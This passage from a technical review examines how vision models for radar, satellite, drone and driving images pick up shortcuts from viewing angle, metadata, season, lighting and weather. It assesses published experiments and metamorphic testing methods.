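Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt, although the two were almost level on whole images. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the result shows only that it can get more out of the background when it has nothing else. In the new scenes, cutting away the surroundings raised its accuracy by 9.3 points, against 8.0 for ConvNeXt, a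 difference too small to show that SARATR-X relies more on the surroundings. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned terrain texture during pretraining, when it had to fill in missing parts of radar images, but has not tested the idea.

### When the viewing angle becomes a cue

The ground is not the only thing that can differ between training and use. The depression angle changes a vehicle's radar image too, and Shaya measured the cost of meeting an angle that was missing from the training data. Every network trained on 230 ATRNet-STAR images per class, however many angles they came from, so extra angles never meant extra data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The results for networks trained at a single angle show the pattern:

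| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Shaya notes that this might change with much more data at each angle.

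The size of the gap does not fully explain the results, since they ranged from 37% to 73% at a 15° gap, and 60° was the hardest angle to generalise to. Shaya suggests, without testing it, that shadows and layover change fastest at steep angles. Shadows in fact change faster at shallow angles. A shadow shrinks from 3.7 times the vehicle's height at 15° to 1.7 times at 30°, but only from 1.0 times at 45° to 0.6 times at 60°. Layover fits the explanation better. In images projected onto the ground, it shifts the top of an object towards the radar by the object's height times the tangent of the depression angle, so the shift grows from 0.6 times the height at 30° to 1.0 times at 45° and 1.7 times at 60°.

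These losses reflect distribution shift without a shortcut, since every vehicle type appeared equally often at each training angle. In a further experiment, Shaya made the angle predict the type. The networks trained on images from two angles. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types appeared at both angles and the other ten only at the first, so those ten were never the right answer for a training image from the second angle.

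With 15° as the first angle and 60° as the second, the network's accuracy at 60° on the missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at 60°. It labelled 89.5% of the missing vehicles' images as one of the other 30 types. These mistakes made up 98% of its errors on the missing vehicles, compared with 77% if its errors had been spread evenly. Shaya interprets this to mean that the network had learned to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the types it had seen at 60°.

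The angle plays the same role here as sunshine in the tank legend, and the average again hides the loss. The other 30 types scored 68.6% at 60°, so accuracy over all 40 rose from 22% to roughly 54% even though it fell for the ten missing types. Since a radar operator always knows the angle, Shaya proposes comparing it with the angles on file for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

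All these results are evidence about place and viewing angle, but not direct evidence about weather or light. Radar supplies its own illumination, and most of the ATRNet-STAR flights took place between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., without rain and in light wind. Weather might have affected MSTAR indirectly, because wet vegetation reflects radar differently from dry vegetation.

### Guessing from the metadata alone

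In a Kaggle contest run by the energy company Statoil and its partner C-CORE, one recorded number revealed the label. Entrants had to tell ships from icebergs in SAR images from the Sentinel-1 satellites. Nearly all of the 1,604 labelled training images came with an incidence angle, which describes how the radar beam met the surface. The winners plotted this angle against the label, and their slides, *Winning solution to Kaggle's ship vs Iceberg competition* (Austin and Wang, 2018), describe alternating dense clusters of ships and icebergs.

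In *Statoil / C-CORE Iceberg Classifier Competition*, mlampros (2018), who placed 24th out of 3,343, reported that when a genuine test image had exactly the same angle as a training image, it also had the same label. A lookup table of angles could therefore have classified those images without a neural network.

Sorabatake's *Identification of Sea Ice and Ships on Satellite Images* suggests a physical reason, that a larger angle makes small objects easier to detect. But such an effect should change smoothly with the angle, so it seems unlikely to produce alternating clusters. A reader's comment beneath PyImageSearch's *An interview with David Austin* (2018) offers a more plausible explanation, that the ships came from a shipping lane in the Davis Strait, which the satellite imaged from a limited range of angles, and the icebergs came from elsewhere. If so, an exact angle would identify a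 particular stretch of sea on a particular satellite pass.

The winning team used the angle as a cue. In the interview, Austin calls it a "very important signal", and the slides describe a final step that grouped images with identical angles. The team's log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily, fell from 0.18 for the best single network to 0.082 for the full system. Because the full system also combined more than a hundred networks, these figures don't isolate the angle's contribution. They also don't establish whether the angle would help a ship's crew, and mlampros doubted that a long-term model could use it.

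*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presents a collection of more than a million optical satellite images from over 200 countries. The researchers drew boxes around sites in 62 categories, such as airports and flooded roads, and supplied metadata that include the timestamp, the sun's position and the cloud cover. They also trained a model on the metadata without the images, partly to measure the bias in their own data.

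They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of a category's sites that the model finds with the share of its answers for that category that are right. A perfect model scores 1. The metadata-only model averaged 0.193 across the 62 categories and a network that saw only images averaged 0.679, but the averages cover very different results:

| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Both |
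|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 0.625 | 0.296 | 0.638 |
| Amusement park | 0.622 | 0.746 | 0.898 |
| Impoverished settlement | 0.538 | 0.410 | 0.750 |
| Crop field | 0.514 | 0.888 | 0.930 |
| Barn | 0.292 | 0.695 | 0.717 |
| Hospital | 0.012 | 0.387 | 0.426 |
| Lake or pond | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.687 |
| "False detection" | 0.599 | 0.728 | 0.853 |

The metadata-only model beat this image network in only two categories, flooded roads and impoverished settlements. It scored zero in eight others, including lakes, shipyards and road bridges.

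Location probably explains much of this. The model received a coarse map zone along with the date and time, the viewing angle, the sun's position, the size of a pixel on the ground, and the dimensions of the image and the box. Floods were hard to find, so Christie and colleagues reused data from humanitarian campaigns for some of the rarer categories. If many of the flooded roads came from a few disasters, the model could recognise them from the zone and date alone. Most of the barns were in Europe, because that is where volunteers had labelled them on the public map that supplied the locations.

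The size of the box and the size of a pixel together give the size of the site, which distinguishes an airport from a fountain without using place or light. A strict metadata-only control would leave out the box size because it describes the object.

We can't tell from these scores how much the light contributed. The sun's height follows from the latitude, the date and the time of day, and the model had all three in some form. The dataset includes cloud cover, but Christie and colleagues do not list it among their models' inputs. Isolating the light would require comparing sites within one map zone, with and without the sun angles and the time as inputs. Crop fields would be a good first test because the season might well matter there, but their score of 0.514 could equally come from the fields' location and size.

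Christie and colleagues knew about the geographic bias and added "false detection" boxes to reduce it. Each of these boxes marks something outside the 62 categories, in an image that may also contain a labelled site. Suppose one image has a box around a flooded road and a false detection box around an ordinary building. The date, place, sun and cloud are the same for both, so a model that uses only those values must give both boxes the same answer and get at least one wrong. The same method would work for weather in any dataset where two labels occur under exactly the same conditions.

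The boxes did not remove the bias. The metadata-only model still scored 0.599 on false detections, perhaps because their boxes tended to differ in size from the others or were more common in some places. The boxes also do not stop a model from using the metadata to rule out most categories. If the place and date match a known flood, for example, the model can narrow 63 possible answers to two and use the image only to choose between them.

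Adding metadata to the image network raised its average from 0.679 to 0.722. To check whether the gain came only from bias, Christie and colleagues removed every test site that the metadata-only model had classified correctly. The combined network still led, 0.695 to 0.685, which they took as a sign that metadata help in other ways too, but about three-quarters of its advantage had gone. This drop somewhat exaggerates the role of bias, because the removed sites include any where the metadata were fair evidence. Their test images could not settle the question in any case, because the researchers had deliberately spread the map zones, viewing angles and categories evenly between training and test. A better test would use floods in places and years that the training data did not cover.

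## Comparing errors across conditions in existing datasets

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without altering any images. They can sort a labelled test set by season, time of day or weather and compare the error rates, or train a network on images from one condition and test it on images from another. The data often exist already, since satellite images come with a date and many driving datasets record the light and the weather.

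Error rates are easy to compare across conditions, but the differences are hard to interpret. A higher error rate at night could come from signal loss, unfamiliar images or a shortcut. The night images may also be harder for a reason unrelated to lighting, such as people standing further from the camera.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data, shows how misleading a raw gap can be. A network trained to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from other continents, a gap of 26 points. The researchers then trained a second network on a set of the same size that included half of the overseas images, and tested both networks on the other half. The second network scored 63.3% and the Europe-only network 49.6%. So only about 14 of the 26 points came from training only on European images,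 and the rest came from the overseas images being harder.

The same reasoning works for weather and light. If score(A→B) is the score of a network trained under condition A and tested under condition B, then

score(A→A) − score(A→B) = [score(A→A) − score(B→B)] + [score(B→B) − score(A→B)]

The left bracket measures how much harder condition B is even for a network trained on it, including the effect of signal loss. The right bracket measures how much worse a network performs when trained under the wrong condition. It includes the effects of both unfamiliarity and shortcuts, which the formula cannot separate.

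### Buildings in Warsaw, month by month

In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) compared errors across the whole year. They collected Sentinel-2 images of the Warsaw region from 65 dates with little cloud, and took the true building outlines from Poland's official map database. They trained a separate network on each date and kept the best one for each calendar month. Then they tested all twelve on every date in eight areas, ranging from the city centre to scattered farms.

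Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the number of correctly marked building pixels divided by the total of correct, false and missed ones. A perfect map scores 1. With pixels ten metres wide, even good maps scored below 0.5 on average. The results for images corrected for the atmosphere were:

| Network trained in | Tested on images from | Median IoU |
|---|---|---|
| May, June, July or August | May to August | 0.39–0.44 |
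| February or March | February to October | mostly 0.32–0.41 |
| December | December | 0.17 |
| December | January | 0.19 |
| December | almost every other month | 0.09–0.13 |

For ten of the twelve months, the network trained on that month's images performed best. The summer networks performed almost equally well on summer images but worse on images taken after September.

Romaszewski and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is vegetation. A roof's spectrum hardly changes between March, July and October, but deciduous woodland becomes much brighter in the near infrared in summer, so buildings stand out against it. The second is the height of the sun. At Warsaw's latitude, a ten-metre building casts a shadow of about 6 metres (less than one pixel) when the satellite passes in late June and about 42 metres (about four pixels) in late December. They acknowledge that they tested neither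 explanation in a controlled experiment.

Their own figures allow a partial check. Each network had two scores for its own month, one on the image it was trained on (over a separate validation area) and one across all of that month's images (over the test areas):

| Month | Images | Same image, validation area | All images, test areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| March | 9 | 0.415 | 0.373 |
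| May | 6 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| August | 6 | 0.425 | 0.427 |
| September | 8 | 0.425 | 0.393 |
| October | 5 | 0.425 | 0.351 |
| November | 5 | 0.414 | 0.321 |
| December | 4 | 0.422 | 0.174 |

The validation scores are almost the same all year. If long shadows hid many buildings, the December network should have done badly on its own image, but it scored 0.422 there, about as well as the August network. The winter losses appear only when a network is tested on other dates and areas. Signal loss may still explain part of the drop, because the test areas include tall buildings and dense blocks that the validation area may lack. But unfamiliar ground seems more likely to explain most of it, particularly in December.

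The December network was trained on an image with snow, which only half of the December images had. Romaszewski and colleagues suggest that the snow made buildings easier to distinguish. The same network scored at most 0.13 on summer images, while the summer networks scored more than 0.4. July shadows are short and hide very little, so signal loss cannot explain the gap.

Every pixel of a training image has the same date, sun and weather, so the network in this experiment could not have used the season itself as a shortcut for finding buildings. It could have used the look of the surroundings, which does help predict which pixels are buildings. From a snowy image, a network could learn to mark whatever is not white, and from a summer image, whatever is not green. Each rule would fail in the other season. On an August image, the network missed the Copernicus Science Centre, which has plants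 on its roof. This error fits the summer rule, but it involves only one building, and the plants physically cover the roof, so the cause could equally be signal loss.

IoU combines wrongly marked and missed pixels, so it cannot show whether the December network learned to mark anything that isn't white or learned how roofs look under snow. On summer images, a network that did the first would mark far too much of the snowless landscape, whereas one that did the second might mark almost nothing. Counting the two kinds of error separately on those images would distinguish these explanations.

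Neither of the proposed explanations accounts for the order of the months. February has a lower sun and less greenery than October, but its score was higher, 0.408 against 0.351. In the images without atmospheric correction, the two months scored nearly the same, at 0.329 and 0.341. There were three February dates and five October dates, so a single unusual day could change the order.

### Drone images rarely record the light

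Drone researchers often cannot make this comparison because their datasets do not record the conditions. *Archangel* (Shen, Lee et al., 2022) lists 14 earlier aerial datasets, of which only UAVDT records lighting. UAVDT sorts conditions into three broad categories and does not label people. The Archangel dataset adds precise drone positions and body poses for about 220,000 real photographs of people and mannequins, but records lighting only for its computer-generated images. Its results on real photographs therefore show how altitude and distance affect detection, but not whether lighting does.

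A drone dataset with equal numbers of day and night videos could still contain a lighting cue. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) presents such a dataset, and some of its night videos show crowded night markets. A network trained on those scenes might associate darkness with crowds, whereas on a quiet road one would expect darkness to mean fewer people.

### A null result on night driving

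*WILDS* also uses BDD100K, a large set of driving images from New York and California, to test the effect of time of day. For each image, the network predicted which of nine categories of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, were present. The researchers trained it on 64,993 images from all times of day and compared its results on two test sets, one with the same mix of times and one with no daytime images.

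The network averaged 87.1% on the mixed images and 89.7% on the non-daytime images. Scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs, so random variation in training does not explain the difference. If about half of the mixed images were taken in daytime, the network must have scored roughly 85% on those, about five points lower than on the non-daytime images.

This is good evidence against a large loss from darkness in this task, but it is unsurprising because the network trained on plenty of dark images. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection with Prototype-based Mean-teacher* (2023) counts 36,728 daytime images, 27,971 night images and 5,027 dawn or dusk images in BDD100K's training data, so about 47% were not taken by day. *WILDS* suggests that the task mattered too, since tail lights may be enough to recognise that an image contains a car, but drawing an accurate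 box around the car is harder in the dark. Earlier work on detection and segmentation had found worse results at night.

However, the test does not rule out a shortcut, because equal numbers of day and night images do not remove the correlation between lighting and label that a shortcut relies on. If pedestrians are rarer at night in the training images, they are probably rarer in the night test images too, and a network that has learned to predict fewer pedestrians at night will score better.

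Accuracy can rise while the network gets worse at finding people. Suppose 40% of day images and 15% of night images contain a pedestrian. By day, the network recognises 80% of the images with pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. At night, it recognises 50% and raises a false alarm in 2%. Its accuracy is then 86% by day and 91% at night, because most night images contain no pedestrians and it classifies nearly all of those correctly. Average accuracy over nine categories could hide the same pattern.

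### Object counts by day and night

Counts from several datasets suggest that objects are often rarer at night, though not everywhere. In *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded drives along the same 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night. They report an average of 20.6 labelled objects per frame by day, 15.0 at dusk and 12.8 at night. Dividing their total object counts by the number of frames gives somewhat higher averages, but on either calculation the night drive had about 40% fewer objects per frame than the day drive. The mix of object types stayed much the same.

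The fall is larger on an expressway in Xi'an, China. Of the 57,059 labelled vehicles in the traffic-camera dataset from *Let There be Light* (2021), 40,168 are in the 1,200 daytime images and the remaining 16,891 are in the 1,000 night images. The average falls from about 33 vehicles per image by day to about 17 at night.

BDD100K has a similar imbalance among pedestrians, despite its even mix of day and night images. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) labelled the larger pedestrians in its validation images, and their table lists 372 by day and 84 at night. The validation set contains roughly 5,250 daytime images and 3,950 night ones, so there were about 71 large pedestrians per thousand images by day and 21 at night. Their text gives a night total of 144, perhaps because it includes people whose skin tone nobody could judge. Even with that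 figure, large pedestrians were about twice as common per image by day.

Foot traffic varies with place and time of day. *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise* (2025) found that foot traffic near one road peaked between 3 and 5 p.m. and fell considerably at night. *Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics* (2019) found that weekend pedestrian numbers in Manhattan rose steadily through the day until night. A network trained on data from the first road could learn to associate darkness with fewer pedestrians, and that association would then be wrong for Manhattan on a Saturday evening.

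These counts show that a cue is present, but not that a detector uses it. The BDD100K figures may also exaggerate the cue, since an annotator can miss a pedestrian in the dark.

### Time of day and skin tone

Wilson and colleagues found that detectors located pedestrians with darker skin less accurately than those with lighter skin. They compared errors by time of day to check whether lighting explained the gap. It could have if the darker-skinned pedestrians in the data appeared more often at night, when detection is harder.

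Average precision here counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, eight detectors trained on everyday photographs averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. At 0.5, the scores were nearly equal, at 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

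For the check on time of day, they used a detector trained on BDD100K:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, day | 297 | 75 |
| Pedestrians, night | 69 | 15 |
| Average precision at 0.75, day | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Average precision at 0.75, night | 41.7% | 53.2% |

The gap was about as large in daylight as in the full set, but it reversed at night. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that time of day caused the overall gap, and warned that the night sample was small.

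The share of pedestrians who appeared at night supports that conclusion more strongly than the night scores do. It was about 19% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 17% for darker-skinned ones. Even if night made detection much harder, it would have lowered the two groups' overall scores by similar amounts, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

The reversal, however, is very weak evidence. Wilson and colleagues use a rough bound on sampling error, √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of pedestrians and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For the 15 darker-skinned pedestrians at night, with δ at 5%, the bound is 45 percentage points, far larger than the 11.5-point reversal. By the same bound, the daytime gap is also uncertain. The overall gap has more support because it recurred across detectors and on the larger training set.

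For lighter-skinned pedestrians, average precision at the strict level was 22 points lower at night than by day, but only 10 points lower at the lenient level. This fits the suggestion in *WILDS* that darkness interferes more with drawing an accurate box than with detecting the object, although the night figures are based on only 69 people.

### Night losses without a night shortcut

Current detectors still do much worse at night if they have never trained on night images. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a separate driving dataset with images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Compared with clear days, average precision at the 0.5 level fell by 50% to 63% at night and by no more than 3% in fog.

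The training data for these detectors contained no images of roads in darkness, rain or snow, so the detectors could not have learned that such roads are empty. A link between darkness and the label in that data therefore cannot have caused the night gap, however large it is.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but the dataset changes too. A fair baseline would be clear daytime images from ACDC. Some of the results also depend on very few objects. For the YOLO11m detector, average precision on trucks fell by 91% at night, but the night images contained only 22 trucks. Mahin and colleagues explain the stable results for cars by the cars' size and distinctive shape, but this does not fit the poor results for buses. A simpler explanation is that the training images contained 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses.

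Rößle and colleagues removed the problem of unfamiliar darkness by training and testing separately at each time of day. They compared a camera detector with one that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser pulses and does not need daylight:

| Average precision | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.9 | 35.7 | 22.4 |
| Lidar | 79.3 | 72.5 | 66.1 |

The lidar detector lost 13.2 points between day and night, although darkness does not hide objects from lidar. Rößle and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer nearby objects. The night network also had fewer than half as many labelled objects available as the day network. The camera detector lost almost the same number of points, 13.5, but from a much lower starting score, so it lost 38% of its score, compared with 17% for the lidar detector. Darkness probably explains some of the camera detector's loss,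 but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to darkness. Each detector trained under only one kind of light, so it could not have learned to use lighting as a cue to which objects to expect.

The comparison depends on one drive at each time of day, and the test frames come from the same drives as the training frames. Repeating the route on several nights would show how much the figures vary.

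### Misses and false alarms

In the earlier example of a hundred pedestrians in the dark, counting false alarms separated signal loss from a learned expectation of empty roads. Mahin and colleagues report precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), from which one can work out the false alarms. For YOLO11m and pedestrians, the results are:

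| Condition | Pedestrians per 100 images | Share found | False alarms per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 119 | 55% | 22 |
| Fog | 49 | 45% | 8 |
| Rain | 110 | 42% | 18 |
| Snow | 157 | 47% | 17 |
| Night | 170 | 36% | 22 |

At night the detector found a much smaller share of the pedestrians than by day but raised as many false alarms. This looks like signal loss or unfamiliarity, because a detector that had only become stricter about reporting people would have raised fewer false alarms.

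In fog, both hits and false alarms fell, which looks more like a bias against reporting pedestrians. But these detectors were never trained on foggy images, so they cannot have learned that fog means empty roads. Fog may instead lower all their scores. False alarms may also have fallen because the foggy images, which contain fewer than half as many pedestrians as the clear ones, show emptier places with less to mistake for a person. A better measure would compare false-alarm rates between foggy and clear images of similar streets with no pedestrians.

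The same score threshold must also apply to all of these images. YOLO's standard evaluation software picks the threshold that best balances precision and recall on each test set. If Mahin and colleagues kept that setting, a general fall in scores at night would have lowered the threshold, which would have partly hidden the fall.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) varied the threshold of an existing detector, YOLOv8x, without retraining it. At a threshold where the detector missed 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold brought the night miss rate back down to 20%, but the detector then raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

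If night had only lowered every score by the same amount, a lower threshold would have recovered the missed objects with no more false alarms than by day. The large number of false alarms suggests that the detector had trouble telling objects from background. But the 20% miss rate was also a demanding target, because the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even at the lowest threshold allowed. Without a daytime count of false alarms on the same roads at the same miss rate, it is hard to say how many of them are due to the dark.

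Taylor and colleagues also report a null result on separate thresholds. They defined the cost of a detector's errors as

cost = λ × misses + false alarms,

where λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed this cost by between −2% and +3% compared with a single threshold. If weather had badly distorted the scores, separate thresholds should have helped much more.

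This is evidence against a large distortion, but not against a learned expectation that happens to be correct. Total loss is lowest when the detector keeps each detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), or 9.1% if λ is 10. If a detector has learned that pedestrians are rarer at night, and they are, its lower night scores are accurate probabilities and the same threshold still minimizes total loss. But it misses a larger share of the pedestrians present at night, and a comparison of total loss will not reveal this.

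Fog was an exception. Taylor and colleagues fitted a second model on BDD100K to convert the detector's output into probabilities. In foggy images from another dataset, about 17% of the detections with probabilities near the 9.1% cutoff were real. The second model therefore underestimated these probabilities in fog, and a user who relied on them would have discarded detections worth keeping.

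## Changing the weather while keeping the scene

Mahin and colleagues' detector may have raised fewer false alarms in fog because of the fog itself or because the foggy streets were emptier. A counterfactual image removes this ambiguity by showing the same scene with only one condition changed, such as day turned to night. If the road, cars and people stay the same and the output changes, the cause must be the new condition or a side effect of how the tester made the image.

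Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. It compares two outputs of a program with each other, so the tester does not need to know the right answer to either. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form,

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x,

where p is the program, f changes the input and g is the change that the output should undergo. For example, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so a program that returns 0.5 for one angle must return −0.5 for its negative. If it doesn't, it has a fault, even if nobody has looked up the true sine. For a network that steers a car, f might add rain to the picture, and g would leave the steering angle alone.

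### What a changed output proves

A counterfactual pair alone can't prove that a network learned a shortcut, even if it proves that the network's output depends on the weather or light. Turning day into night also hides people and may produce an image unlike any in the training data, and either could change the output. More careful edits can rule out some of these explanations.

One option is to edit scenes that don't contain the object. In the earlier example of a thousand photographs, 450 showed an empty field under a clear sky. If adding cloud to those makes the classifier switch to "tank", signal loss cannot be the reason, because there was no tank to hide. Unfamiliarity is also an unlikely reason, because half of the training photographs were cloudy.

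Darkening an empty road won't expose a detector that has learned "dark means empty", because the change only pushes it towards the right answer. A tester could instead darken the sky and buildings but leave the pedestrian's pixels untouched. If the detector then misses the pedestrian, the darkening can't have hidden them. The detector might still have missed them because a sunlit person on a dark street looks unfamiliar. To check for that, the tester could run the same images through a detector trained on data in which pedestrians are as common by night as by day.

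### Image filters and the first steering tests

Applying a filter, which changes the pixel values by a fixed rule, takes the least computation of any way to make a counterfactual image. A simple fog filter lowers the contrast, and a simple night filter darkens the picture. Filters leave every object in place, but they omit many effects of weather. As Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues note in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), filters don't add reflections to a wet road or put snow where it would really settle.

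Fog shows how much a crude filter can get wrong. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, roughly according to

brightness seen = true brightness × e^(−βd) + haze brightness × (1 − e^(−βd)),

where d is the distance and β is the thickness of the fog. Suppose that β is 0.02 per metre, the haze has a brightness of 200 and a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40. The coat appears at 69 from ten metres away and at 178, almost lost in the haze, from a hundred. A filter that treats the whole picture alike gives both coats the same brightness. Some filters avoid this by using a measured distance for each pixel, which not every dataset provides.

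Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used Photoshop filters to add rain and fog to road images. They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online school. No single steering angle is correct for a given image, so they allowed some variation and counted an error only when

(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² > λ × the network's average squared error on the original images.

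They scaled the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. The average squared error of the network called Rambo was 0.05, so with λ set to 5 it had to be more than 12.5 degrees from the human driver's angle before an image counted. At that setting the errors were:

| Network | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 27 | 4,112 |
| Chauffeur | 650 | 201 |
| Epoch | 64 | 135 |
| All three | 741 | 4,448 |

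The steering network Rambo accounts for 92% of the fog errors, probably because its input is the differences between three consecutive images rather than the images themselves. A constant haze cancels out when one image is subtracted from another, but lower contrast shrinks the differences. If fog halves the contrast, a difference of 40 becomes 20, which weakens the only signal the network receives. The fog total is therefore weak evidence about steering networks in general.

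The rule compares the network with the human driver, so it could also count images that the network already got wrong before the edit. This was probably uncommon, because the average squared error among the images that broke the rule was 0.035 before the edit and 0.41 after it. Tian and colleagues report similar differences for rain and fog.

They also retrained Epoch on some of the altered images. Its error in synthetic fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10, matching its earlier error on clear images. This suggests that the fog filter had removed little that the network needed, and that most of the added error came from unfamiliarity with foggy images. But they randomly split the frames of one recording into training and test sets, so many test frames probably had near-duplicates in the training set.

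DeepTest provides good evidence that synthetic weather can change the steering angle a network outputs, but no evidence that the network learned a shortcut. A network could learn to use fog as a cue for steering only if the foggy parts of its training drives curved more to one side, and Tian and colleagues did not test for that. They also did not use these outputs to steer a car, so the test did not measure harm.

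The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that DeepTest's filters cannot simulate complex weather. DeepTest's successor, DeepRoad, replaced the filters with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to generate images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

Researchers still use filters. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 kinds of image alteration in the literature and tested 32. They left out GANs, which work only on images like those they were trained on, and style transfer, which distorted colours and textures too much. They set each filter's maximum strength just below the level at which they could no longer understand the scene themselves. This gives some protection against signal loss, since a person could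 still interpret every test image.

Every category of alteration tested caused failures, including random noise and patterns drawn across the picture. A network that fails under a fog filter might therefore fail under almost any alteration of similar strength, and the failure may have nothing to do with fog.

### DRIVE-C and its night clips

In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied filters to ten clean clips, each about four seconds long, from driving video filmed in Michigan over two days in April 2026. Aher altered every clip in twelve ways, including fog, rain, snow, glare and underexposure, at five strengths each, producing 600 altered clips. Each one lines up pixel for pixel with its original. The clips have no boxes around cars or people, but a metamorphic test doesn't need them because it can compare a detector's output on the original and altered versions.

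The clean clips are much less suitable for comparing real day with real night. All three night clips show city streets under cloud, whereas the seven day clips include a freeway, two country roads and a car park, and three are sunny. Only one day clip is both urban and cloudy, so a tester who holds scene type and weather constant can compare only that clip with the three night clips. All the night clips are also in the test half of the data, which leaves no night scenes in the development half for tuning a system. Aher warns users about both problems.

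The baseline model supplied with the dataset also handles darkness poorly. It gives each clip a health score between 0 and 1, where a low score means a badly degraded camera image. Clean clips averaged 0.380 and altered ones 0.283. Two of the clean night clips scored only 0.149 and 0.181, and the model labelled both "vignetting", a darkening towards the corners of the image. Aher attributes this to the model's difficulty telling natural low light from synthetic damage.

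Two clips from cloudy city streets would be weak evidence on their own that darkness was responsible. The altered clips are much stronger evidence, because underexposure lowered the model's average score from 0.353 at the mildest level to 0.059 at the strongest while the scenes stayed the same. The model therefore responds to darkness, which is right for an underexposed camera but wrong on an ordinary night, when such a monitor in a car might report a camera fault. Responding to darkness would count as a shortcut if most of the dark images in the model's training data were damaged ones, which seems plausible, though Aher does not report whether they were.

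### Simulators and generated weather

A driving simulator renders images from a three-dimensional description of the scene, so the tester can change the weather and render the same moment again. The tester also knows the exact position of every object and can let the driving software control the vehicle. The main work is building the scenes and connecting the software to the simulator, and the main artefact is that the images look like computer graphics. Ruck and colleagues warn that behaviour under synthetic conditions does not necessarily predict behaviour on real roads.

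Lambertenghi and colleagues ran their filters in simulators as well as on stored images, because earlier research had found that tests on stored images miss failures of the whole system. In a simulator, a small steering error moves the car, which changes the next image and may cause a larger error. As a result, a clear run and a foggy run soon stop showing the same scene. A simulated drive is therefore better evidence of harm than a pair of still images, but weaker evidence of which cue caused the harm.

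Generative editing changes a real photograph according to a written instruction, such as one to add heavy rain and wet road surfaces. Because the editor was trained on many photographs, it can add reflections and the glow of headlights. It can also repaint things that should stay the same, such as a lane marking or a distant pedestrian. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) limits this risk by running the image generator Stable Diffusion XL at a strength of 0.2, where 0 leaves the picture unchanged and 1 replaces it. This low setting should keep the road in place, but it also limits how much the weather can change.

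Ruck and colleagues compared two popular filter libraries with four generative editors. They used each method to change 40 clear-day images to fog, rain, snow and night. Three AI models that can interpret images then compared every result with its original and accepted it only if the weather looked convincing and the objects were still in place. The models accepted results from the best editor about 3.6 times as often as results from the best filter library. Fog was the easiest condition to produce, while night remained difficult.

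The judges also rejected some real photographs of bad weather, and in most conditions the leading editors did at least as well as real photographs. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the judges saw each real photograph alone and decided only whether the weather looked real, while they also checked the edited images for misplaced objects. An editor might also outscore real photographs because its fog looks more typical than most real fog. Ruck and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' decisions with people's.

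*HorizonWeaver* (2026) covers a wider range of conditions, with five kinds of weather, four times of day and the four seasons. When it edits part of an image, it uses an AI model to discard results with distorted shapes or inconsistent lighting. This should remove the worst artefacts, but a network might still react to traces the checking model misses.

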